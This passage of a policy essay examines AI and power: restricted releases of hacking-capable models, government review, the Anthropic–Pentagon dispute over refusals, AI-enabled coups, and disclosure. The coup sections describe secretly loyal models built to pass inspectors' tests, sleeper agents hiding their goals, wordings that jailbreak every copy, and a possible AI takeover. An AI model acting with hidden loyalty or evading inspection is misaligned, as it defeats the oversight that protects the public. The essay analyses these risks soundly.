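The same numbers also show the argument's limits. Once customers have installed the fix, keeping the model restricted no longer helps with that flaw, although defenders may need time to find others. A software maker that the developer leaves out gets no head start, so its customers are still exposed for 88 days when attackers obtain a similar model. Restriction is therefore easiest to defend when it is temporary and many defenders have access. Anthropic's expansion of access from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months fits that description fairly well, but OpenAI's unnamed group is harder to judge.

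This reasoning works less well for biological weapons, because nobody can fix people's vulnerability to a pathogen in 90 days. A restriction meant to prevent an engineered pandemic might have to last for years, which would also concentrate power for longer. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside acknowledge in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that keeping AI in few hands may reduce terrorism but worsen inequality of power.

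### How long does the advantage last?

If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead in April, an ordinary frontier model would have caught up around November 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (2025) compared open and closed models on a general index of capability. Adding its three-month lag gives an estimate of February 2027 for an open model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. The confidence interval alone runs from October 2026 to August 2027. The lag may also have changed since 2025, or be longer for hacking than for general ability.

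Some of the capability may already be available in open models. Epoch AI cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. But recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines, and an attacker would still have to turn the flaw into a working attack.

Progress is also speeding up. The AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened its estimate to 4.7 months in February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. If that pace continues, open models could reach Mythos Preview's level sooner.

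Anthropic's own results suggest that a restricted capability quickly stops being exceptional. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete cyberattacks. By October, Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's less restricted line of models, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. The price has also fallen, from $25 per million input tokens (the units of text that a model reads) for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2.

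This seems to help both the critics and the defenders. An advantage that lasts less than a year is unlikely to give anyone a permanent monopoly. But by the time outsiders can use Mythos Preview's capabilities, Mythos 5.2 is far ahead, with a score of 76.3% in the same test. Although each restriction is temporary, the people with access can stay ahead for as long as developers keep restricting the newest model.

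### Controlling the chips

A government that can't stop models from spreading might try to control the computing power needed to train and run them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, explains why this is easier than controlling data or algorithms. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. A government could track large purchases, decide who gets chips, or enforce safety rules by cutting off developers that break them.

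Chip controls could also slow down the open models. But they would create an unusually powerful gatekeeper, which could cut off a political opponent as easily as a reckless developer. Sastry and colleagues warn about this danger and about the loss of privacy if officials monitor what people compute. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, reserving controls for severe risks, reviewing them regularly and adding procedural safeguards against abuse.

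Scarce computing power can restrict access even without a law. When a developer doesn't have enough to serve everyone, someone has to wait, and a government that demands to be served first can present that demand as a matter of security.

### When the government decides

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and suggested that AI companies might want regulation to crush competitors. Mythos changed the administration's attitude. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that by the following spring the administration was discussing a formal review of new models before release. The article's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models.

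Such reviews reduce a developer's control over the evidence, because officials can test a model for themselves. They also give the government more say over who else gets the model. The White House opposed a plan to extend Mythos Preview from roughly 50 companies to 120, partly to protect the public from security risks. It also opposed the plan to protect the government's own access, because it worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government customers as well, which Anthropic denied.

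The government was already a privileged user of Mythos. Platformer reports that the National Security Agency was using it to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. Because the agency protects American systems and also spies on foreign ones, it could report a flaw to Microsoft or keep it for its own use, and outsiders cannot tell which it does.

On June 12 the government went further, using Commerce Department export controls to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said the order gave no specific details of the danger. Officials had told it about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Anthropic said the technique it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which OpenAI's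 GPT-5.5 could also find.

The order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about the jailbreak, according to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm. Amazon's cloud business was one of the first Glasswing partners. If RANE's account is accurate, a company with privileged access to one version of the model helped persuade the government to withdraw it from everyone. Amazon's motive isn't obvious, since it sells access to Anthropic's models.

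Some observers thought safety was a pretext. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in February Trump had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 had the same abilities but faced no such controls also fits that view. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

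There is also evidence against a pretext. The administration pressed OpenAI to limit its next model too, and OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Anthropic itself had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said of the company's warnings, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves". His criticism seems a little unfair, because Anthropic had also told the public that Fable's safeguards made it much less dangerous. But a developer that restricts its own model can't easily object when the government takes the danger seriously.

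The dispute ended through negotiation. Anthropic's executives met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and on June 26 his department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", Wingrove and Metz report. Four days later, Anthropic announced that the controls on Fable 5 had also been relaxed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A start-up might not have been able to meet the secretary, or have survived two weeks without its best product.

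Critics of government review fear that officials will block models they consider "woke", or demand favours in return for approval. A law could make this harder by requiring officials to publish their criteria, give reasons for their decisions and allow appeals to a court. Anthropic said in June that it accepts the government's right to block unsafe models under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". People who apply to Anthropic for access to its restricted models could ask the company for a similar process. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over projects like Glasswing. That body could also hear appeals from applicants a developer turns away.

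## Does making AI obedient strengthen whoever commands it?

Restricting access to a model limits who can use it. Alignment research affects how reliably the model does what those users want. Most people who work on alignment hope to prevent a catastrophe, but some worry that success would also help a dictator. Their argument, sometimes called the alignment trap, goes like this:

- Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate with them, and those people can refuse.
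- AI systems could take over those people's work.
- Alignment research makes AI systems do what their operators want.
- If alignment research succeeds, it will therefore remove a limit on rulers' power.

Safety work could concentrate power as a side effect, even if no one is using safety as a cover. A researcher could work on alignment because she sincerely fears a disaster, and a general could later use her methods to build an army that never disobeys him.

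### Do rulers need willing helpers?

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Their opponents gathered around the Russian parliament building. Commanders of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm it, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

Refusal doesn't always work. Two years earlier, Major General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead China's 38th Army against protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and the army moved in under other officers. A ruler needs helpers but rarely any particular one, so refusal is most effective when he can't find replacements in time. Helpers also limit rulers without openly refusing. Informants lie, officials stall, and a dictator can never be sure which of his generals is plotting against him.

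The claim that AI could take over these people's work is about future AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. The paper describes this as far beyond the AI of its time, although many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. AI has so far come closest to this level in hacking, as the tests of Mythos Preview showed, but it is still a long way from being able to replace an army.

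A ruler wouldn't have to replace everyone, though. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Office work may matter as much as fighting, because governments often lack the staff to make full use of their legal powers. A police force that has the staff to read the messages of a few hundred suspects could use cheap AI labour to read almost everyone's.

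The argument is weaker where it moves from alignment to obedience. An aligned model, one that reliably does what people intend, could follow the user, the company that built it, the law, or some idea of the public good. A training method that gets a model to follow a list of principles can probably also get it to follow one person's orders. But alignment removes a limit on rulers only if someone trains the model to obey them, which depends on who controls the training and who can check it.

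### How AI could help a small group seize power

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but plotters rarely attempt them in mature democracies. Davidson and colleagues explain that soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their fellow soldiers to be loyal too. AI could let a plotter seize power without the help of soldiers.

A leader might openly demand AI workers that are loyal to him, meaning that their developers trained them to put his orders first. In one of the study's scenarios, a military facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him, as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both him and the law but don't make clear which comes first, so some of them will carry out his illegal orders. This can happen even if nobody is planning a coup when the military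 buys the robots.

Loyalty could also be secret. Suppose a chief executive replaces his engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions. He orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and each generation does the same to the next. Eventually the military buys one of these models. Its inspectors may test the model carefully and still find nothing, because the systems that built it worked hard to get it through the tests. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but only as simple demonstrations. Davidson and colleagues admit that it would currently be very hard to do this to a prominent model in secret, because it takes much technical work by people who might notice or talk.

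Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to a model much more capable than anyone else's. They could use it to hack into military systems, design weapons, or get excellent political advice. The study estimates that a company could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies by 2030 if AI could do a person's work with no more computation than a human brain needs. If every faction had access to such a model, they could keep each other in check.

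These dangers reinforce each other. An executive with exclusive access to the best model for AI research could hide a loyalty in an AI system that auditors with weaker models can't find. These are hypothetical scenarios, since no such coup has happened. They tend to assume that one group gets far ahead and that its competitors, employees and inspectors fail to notice, which is much easier to imagine when the group works in secret.

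### Secrecy and the single project

A developer has good reasons to keep its model's weights from thieves and its most dangerous capabilities from the public. But people at the top can use the same reasons to exclude everyone else. Davidson and colleagues expect that a head of state could demand exclusive access by citing national security, and that a chief executive could demand unmonitored access by arguing that it would make him more productive or reduce legal risk. Employees now need powerful models to do their research, but once AI can do the research, a company could take away their access too. Outsiders might not know what the model can do. In April 2025, when their study appeared, no rule required companies to publicly disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally.

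Security requires less secrecy than this. A legislator could learn that a company's model can break into military networks, and that the chief executive is using a third of the company's computing power for an unrecorded project, without learning how to break into those networks. Davidson and colleagues would give such information to auditors, many employees and legislators from all major parties. They also want security that protects against misuse by senior executives. For example, a company could require several people to approve any use of a model without safeguards, and store a hash of the weights in several places so that others can detect tampering.

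They accept that some capabilities are too dangerous to publish. They think hacking tools should go first to the people who secure critical systems, with several independent parties monitoring how the tools are used. This resembles the restricted release of Mythos, but with much more outside supervision. They consider the worst arrangement to be a single person or group having access that nobody else can monitor.

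Security is also a common argument for merging AI companies into one project under government supervision. A US congressional commission called in 2024 for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a merger with keeping several projects. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

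| | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western developers | Less, though teams inside it may compete | More, though regulation can limit it |
| Outside scrutiny | Few experts outside the project | Competitors can expose each other's faults |
| Theft of weights | One well-funded target that attracts more serious attacks | More targets, which the state could help to protect |
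| Public access to advanced AI | Little commercial pressure to sell it | Strong pressure to sell it |
| Ties to the government | Very close | Looser |

Merging Western AI projects into one could either lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. Pooling all Western computing power might lengthen it, giving the United States more time to pause when its models became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal American model weights, and bureaucracy could slow a single project down.

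Forethought says it is very unclear whether merging AI projects into one would be good overall, but guesses that it would probably be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. A government could require the merged project to sell access and accept outside checks, but a later government could drop those requirements, whereas competing companies have to sell their models to survive. This seems right, though it depends on the companies being independent of the state. Several projects offer much less protection if the same president can pressure all of them.

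### Would AI that nobody can direct be safer?

The danger of obedient AI is not in itself a reason to stop alignment research, because a powerful model that nobody can direct could take power for itself, which would be no better for the public. Such a model might not prevent a human coup either. Davidson and colleagues note that a plotter might use a model that only appears loyal, and succeed until the model turned on him. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the version of their study posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that an attempted coup would make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time.

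The alignment trap argument is partly right. Davidson and colleagues concede that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned. A general who fears his own robots may decide not to build them, and research that makes them reliable removes that fear. How much this matters depends on the research. Work on making a model carry out any instruction helps plotters as much as anyone else, but better detection of secret loyalties mostly hinders them.

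Researchers could also try to reproduce in software what the Alpha commanders did. In January 2026 Anthropic published what it calls a constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. Much as in the alignment trap, the company reasons that people who seized power illegitimately have needed help from many others. It wants Claude to refuse that help, as a soldier or an official might, even if Anthropic asks for it. The document covers the models Anthropic offers for general use. The company said that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it, and a military might well want a specialised model.

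A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, and a model's refusal differs from a soldier's. China's leaders could replace General Xu with a more compliant officer, but every copy of a model has the same weights, so replacing one copy with another achieves nothing. But a plotter who finds a wording that gets one copy to comply can probably use it on all of them. He can try thousands of wordings, and no copy will report him unless the developer has arranged for that. Anyone who controls the weights can also train the refusal away. AI companies' own employees often use versions with few safeguards, so the protection that refusals provide depends on how well those versions are secured.

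It is also hard to specify what a model should refuse. During a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may disagree about which orders are legal, and the model may have little information about the situation. Much of the help that someone plotting to seize power would need also has legitimate uses. Lobbying is legal, and engineers have to find flaws in military software before they can fix them. Militaries currently build AI that follows instructions and leave legal judgements to human operators, and commanders may not want software that can overrule them.

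For AI research, Davidson and colleagues suggest that a company could allow ambiguous tasks but record them, then check later whether each task fit the job of the person who requested it. They warn against excessive caution, because rules that make a model much less useful give a leader an easy excuse to remove them.

Another safeguard is to divide command so that no single person controls enough military AI to stage a coup. Each officer could command a small group of machines, or a large group could act only with several officials' approval. Suppose three officials must approve an order, and each would approve an illegitimate one 20% of the time. If they decide independently, all three would approve it only 0.8% of the time. If they all rely on the same AI adviser, they may make the same mistake, and the figure could be as high as 20%. Requiring several approvals can also block legitimate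 orders, which could be disastrous in a war. If each official independently approves a legitimate order 95% of the time, all three approve it only about 86% of the time.

Davidson and colleagues therefore also recommend that the military buy AI from several independent developers. The systems could then monitor one another, and one compromised supplier wouldn't control the whole force.

### Who writes the refusals?

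Any rule against illegitimate orders gives some power to whoever writes or interprets it. When a rule is unclear, a model could follow what the rule's writers intended, but nobody else may be able to find that intention in the text. It could follow the likely verdict of a committee, but the committee could stage a coup. It could rely on its own reading of the text, but a clever plotter might exploit a loophole. Davidson and colleagues don't settle on any of these options, and recommend testing models on as many strange cases as possible before anyone depends on them.

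Developers currently write most of the rules for their own models, and they can add limits in their contracts with customers. The study recommends such limits in government contracts because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense tested that claim.

Judge Rita Lin writes in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that Anthropic said Claude wasn't ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic insisted that the government agree not to use it for either. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

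President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded on February 27 and March 3 by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, ordering all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and banning defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The contractor ban covered even non-military business.

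That last measure doesn't seem to protect anyone. If the department feared that Claude would refuse an order in battle, it could remove Claude from its own systems. Stopping a contractor from using Claude to run its payroll wouldn't make soldiers safer.

Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against the government, on March 26. In August she ruled against the government again and called its record of reasons "slim". She found that the government acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). That is close to a finding of pretext, since officials had said their purpose was national security.

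But the department had also made a designation under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and Anthropic challenged it in a different court. In April the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in a military conflict.

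On September 25 the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that a supply chain risk under this statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that the department could reasonably fear the company would use them to block work the department considered necessary.

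The evidence for that fear was modest. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The court asked only whether the department's decision was reasonable, and it interpreted unclear parts of the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

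A refusal in the middle of an operation could get people killed, so the concern had some basis. But neither incident was sabotage, and a department that knows a supplier's limits in advance can plan around them. According to Formosa Deportiva, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The National Security Agency, part of the same department, was also using Anthropic's Mythos that spring to look for software flaws. That work is much less urgent than fighting, though, so the department could consistently have trusted Claude with it but not with combat.

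The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. In October the company asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

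The dispute shows that a developer's limits can check a government, though the check is fragile. Although the department couldn't rewrite Anthropic's terms, it could make refusing expensive. Anthropic had many other customers and could afford to fight in two courts. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might have given in.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government against Anthropic, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials accountable to the president and the public. It also argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology is a risk even if it intends no sabotage. People who agree with Anthropic about surveillance still have reason to take this seriously. Nobody elected its executives, and a company that can forbid spying on citizens could later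 forbid an operation to avoid upsetting an important customer.

How much power a refusal gives a company depends on the alternatives. If the department can buy an equally good model elsewhere, Anthropic's refusal gives the company little power, but it also does little to protect the public, because the department can choose the supplier with the fewest limits. If no other model will do, the refusal protects the public much better but gives one company something close to a veto over military policy. Buying from several developers makes a secret loyalty less dangerous, but it also makes refusals a weaker check unless all the developers refuse the same things.

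Congress could bring that about by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. The limits would then bind the department whichever supplier it used, and voters could have them changed. A law would be less useful against a president willing to break it, and in that case it would help if the models also refused.

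## How can more disclosure leave people knowing less?

Limits on what an AI system may do for a government protect the public only if outsiders can tell when someone breaks them. Legislators therefore often require disclosure, and companies often volunteer it. But disclosure can leave people knowing less than before. It may bury the fact they needed under other material, persuade them to trust someone they were right to doubt, or give a government an excuse to dismiss the inspector who used to find such facts.

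### How a fact reaches a reader

Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi (2016), in *Managing Opacity*, distinguish transparency from visibility and reject the common assumption that an organisation becomes more transparent as it reveals more. They call information visible if it is available, approved for release and accessible to outsiders.

Information is available only if someone recorded it and kept the record. Suppose a company's executives deliberately leave the head of safety out of a meeting to decide whether to release a model. If the minutes list only the people who came, later readers can't discover that the executives excluded her.

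A legal duty to be open can create records that didn't exist before, but it can also lead people to make decisions in private. Before a US law required drug and medical device manufacturers to report their payments to doctors, many of them didn't track those payments systematically. Some American public bodies, such as school boards, have to meet in public, but their members often get around this by settling matters at unofficial meetings, so the public sees little more than their votes.

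Access depends on whether a reader knows that the information exists, can find it, has the skill to understand it, and can spare the effort. In the early 1970s the library of the London School of Economics had three separate catalogues, one of which listed books in the order they had arrived. By law, anyone could see the salaries of professors at American public universities, but for many years that meant a trip to the statehouse to look through a binder. Putting the same figures online made them far more accessible without disclosing anything new.

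Stohl and her co-authors propose that transparency rises with visibility only up to a point, then falls. They call this the transparency paradox. Their argument is theoretical, with illustrations but no measurements, so it doesn't establish how much information is too much. It is also less paradoxical than it sounds, because they count effort as part of access, and by that definition documents that take weeks to read are hard to access. It seems clearer to say that releasing more information makes more of it available but can make any particular fact harder to find.

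Opacity of this kind can be inadvertent. An organisation that emails every notice to everyone teaches people to delete its emails, including the important ones. Opacity can also be strategic, when an organisation that has to disclose something surrounds it with so much else that readers give up or get distracted. Stohl and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which the organisation first gives selected audiences a favourable interpretation. When the full and more neutral account comes out, those audiences think they already know its contents and don't read it closely.

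A voluntary report can also draw attention away from a required one. In 2014 the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington found that companies' voluntary reports on their political contributions differed significantly from their official filings. A reader who found the voluntary report first might never have looked for the filing. The differences don't show that the companies meant to mislead anyone.

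### One bad page

Suppose a company's 80-page report contains one damaging page, and a reader with time for 40 pages chooses them at random. Her chance of finding the damaging page is 40/80, or 1/2. If the company adds 160 harmless pages, her chance falls to 40/240, or 1/6, even though the company has withheld nothing and everything it added may be true.

Length does even more harm when a reader has to connect two facts. Suppose one page gives the result of a safety test and another mentions that the company changed the test halfway through, and neither page is alarming by itself. The chance that she reads both is about 25% in the shorter report and 2.7% in the longer one. Making the report three times as long divides her chance of reading a given page by three, and her chance of reading both by about nine.

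Real readers don't choose pages at random. A good index would lead her to the damaging page, provided the company listed it under a word she would think to look up. Specialists know which sections tend to contain bad news. Six people can also divide the 240 pages between them and read everything. If they each chose 40 pages at random instead, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of them read the damaging page.

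AI tools could help more than any of these, because they can read every page. For their study of public comments on AI policy, Tran and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract citations. In a hand-labelled sample, the model found about 90% of the sentences that contained a citation, and about 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. It found only 65% of authors' affiliations.

They then used Claude Opus 5 to look up 2,714 citations that simpler methods couldn't classify, and accepted only the answers it gave with high confidence. When they checked 623 of those answers, 620 were right. But the model gave high-confidence answers for only half of the citations, so people had to classify the rest.

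A tool that finds the damaging page 90% of the time gives the reader much better odds than 1 in 6, but it will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 5% of the 239 harmless pages, she has about 12 extra pages to check, which she can manage. If it flags 20%, she has about 48, which is more than she has time for. Damaging facts are also harder to find than citations. A citation is easy to describe to a model, but she may not know what damaging fact to look for until she sees it, and the tool can't find it at all if nobody wrote it down.

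### Burying the regulator

Regulators often can't skip any of the information they receive. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) uses the term "information capture" for a company gaining control over a rule by overloading the regulator with information. This links the complaint about transparency to the complaint about power, because the same flood of information that keeps outsiders ignorant gives influence to whoever can afford to produce it.

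In the United States, an agency usually publishes a proposed rule and invites comments from anyone. By law it has to consider all of them, and a court may overturn the final rule if the agency didn't respond adequately to a significant one. A company with enough lawyers and engineers therefore has good reason to raise every objection it can think of, in as much detail as possible, and it doesn't pay for the time officials spend reading them.

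Environmental and consumer groups have to read the same material to answer it. As the argument gets more technical, this costs them more, and they find it harder to convince donors and journalists that the issue matters. Some drop out, leaving the agency facing one well-funded side that can back up its comments with a threat to sue.

Older theories of capture tend to involve officials who hope for political contributions or a job in the industry. Information capture can happen to officials determined to resist it, and Wagner thinks it can happen even if the companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone. It is more troubling than bribery in one respect, since replacing the officials wouldn't help.

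Wagner blames "filter failure" rather than open government itself. She takes the term from the writer Clay Shirky and uses it to mean that nobody has to select or condense what they submit. Appeal courts limit the length of written arguments and the time for spoken ones, so lawyers have to choose their best points. Agencies impose almost no such limits, because they assume that more information is better.

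Her evidence comes mainly from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). One of its rules drew 481 commenters, and its staff spent 1,600 hours on the comments in a single week. In a study of its rules on hazardous air pollutants, industry took part in every rulemaking and wrote more than 76% of the comments. Public interest representatives, who in this study included state and local regulators, took part in fewer than half and wrote an average of 5% of the comments. The agency made, on average, more than ten changes that weakened a rule and two that strengthened it between the proposed and final versions.

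Information capture would produce figures like these, but so could other things. A factory owner has more at stake in a pollution rule than most of the public, and probably knows better which parts of it won't work. An agency that expects objections might also propose a stricter rule than it wants. Wagner concedes that the studies of who comments don't explain the imbalance.

More recent research suggests that long replies to industry don't always mean industry won. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two thirds of the time an agency cited a public comment, it did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from groups with a lot of resources. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record they could defend in court. Even when a flood of comments doesn't change a rule,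 it takes up officials' time and leaves a record that few outsiders can read.

Tran and colleagues found that businesses cite relatively little evidence in their comments on AI, which challenges Wagner's theory less than it appears to. Her theory is largely about volume, but they compared comments of equal length, so a company that wrote far more than a charity wouldn't stand out. They also excluded the reports and articles that commenters attached. Many of the proceedings they studied haven't led to a regulation, so the agencies had less reason to worry that someone would sue over an unanswered comment.

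Tran and colleagues also found that 38 of the 779 commenters made more than half of all citations to a commenter's own work. Ten of the 38 were businesses, and the rest were civil society groups, universities and trade associations or coalitions, so if this is a form of information capture, companies aren't the only ones attempting it.

The hypothetical licensing law shows how information capture could concentrate power. Suppose the licensing office is deciding which weapons tests to require, and three large developers each submit 4,000 pages of data and argument. A start-up's only lawyer, reading 50 pages an hour, would need 240 hours, or six working weeks, to read it all. The officials might then adopt the large developers' own tests because nobody else had described an alternative in enough detail. Even if the developers sincerely believed that such a dangerous subject required 4,000 pages,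 the start-up would still have to pay for tests that its competitors designed.

Wagner's main remedy is to change how courts review rules. If many interests had taken part throughout, judges would defer to the agency. If one side had dominated, judges would be sceptical of that side's challenges to the rule and take much more seriously a challenge from a group that had lacked the resources to take part. The dominant side would then have a reason to keep its opponents involved. She also suggests letting officials work out their own options before any outside group can pressure them or threaten to sue.

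A page limit would be simpler and would have helped the start-up's lawyer, but a strict one could also keep out evidence of danger. A better rule might limit only the length of the main argument and require the company to put everything else in a searchable appendix, with a short explanation of why each part matters.

### What readers make of silence

A company can also mislead readers by choosing which subjects to discuss. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten AI developers. On average, they earned 62% of the available points for disclosing their models' capabilities but only 24% for disclosing the risks.

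According to a well-known economic theory, this kind of selective silence shouldn't work. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose five companies have tested their products for safety, with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest. Each company can publish its score for free but can't lie about it, and buyers pay more for products they think are safer.

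If every company stays silent, a buyer will assume that each product has the average score of 3. The companies that scored 4 and 5 therefore gain by publishing. The buyer now knows that any silent company scored 1, 2 or 3, so she assumes 2. That gives the company with a 3 a reason to publish. She then assumes 1.5, so the company with a 2 publishes as well. Only the company with a 1 has nothing to gain, and she can infer its score from its silence. The buyer learns every score without a law requiring disclosure.

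The theory depends on buyers treating silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game, in which a sender had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback.

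In the example of the five companies, an overly trusting buyer might keep assuming that any silent company has a score of 3. The companies with scores of 1 and 2 would then stay silent, and she would overestimate their safety by 1.5 points on average. She may end up worse informed than if nobody had published anything, in the sense that the published scores make the market look open and she can't tell that the worst products' scores are missing.

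The exception for feedback matters for AI. Someone who keeps buying from companies that don't mention reliability, and keeps getting products that break, will eventually learn that the omission is a bad sign. People can learn about a chatbot's everyday mistakes this way, but not about a model's ability to help someone start a pandemic, because they may get no feedback until one happens.

An article on VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A regulator could do this by publishing a table of standard questions that shows which ones each company hasn't answered. Blank spaces in a table are much easier to notice than a subject that a long report never mentions.

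Even a buyer who reasons perfectly can't always interpret a company's silence, because it may have an innocent explanation. Suppose five of ten companies have never tested their products, and the buyer doesn't know which five. The tested and untested products are equally safe on average, with a mean score of 3. If the tested companies with scores of 1 and 2 stay silent along with the five untested ones, the seven silent companies have a total score of 18, or an average of about 2.6. The company with a score of 3 will still publish, but the companies with scores of 1 and 2 do better by staying silent.

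Requiring every company to say whether it has run the test would solve this problem, because the buyer could then tell the two groups apart and the original argument would apply again. Confidentiality is harder to deal with. If all responsible developers withhold the details of their weapons tests, a developer with an embarrassing result can withhold it too without attracting suspicion. Someone with permission to see the details would have to check them on the public's behalf.

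### Admitting a conflict of interest

Disclosure can backfire even when it concerns the speaker's motives. If a doctor tells a patient that a drug company pays her, he can take her advice about the company's drugs less seriously. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people generally didn't discount biased advice enough, even when the adviser had disclosed the conflict. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased. Advisers felt morally freer to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, and they had a strategic reason to do so, since exaggerating could make up for the listener's scepticism.

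In a hypothetical example, a jar contains $20 in coins, and an adviser who has examined it earns more if his client guesses too high. Without disclosure, he tells her that it contains $24, and she believes him. With disclosure, he says $30, and she takes off $3 because she knows about his conflict of interest, so she guesses $27. She is more sceptical, but her error has grown from $4 to $7. If she had taken off $8, she would have guessed $22, and the disclosure would have helped her.

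Cain and his co-authors examined exaggeration and moral licence further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Deck and Tracy later ran an experiment, reported in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, in which advisers with reputations to protect told clients about the values of several jars of coins and had an incentive to make one jar seem more valuable. Deck and Tracy warn that mandatory disclosure can worsen a conflict of interest, and add that it may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients.

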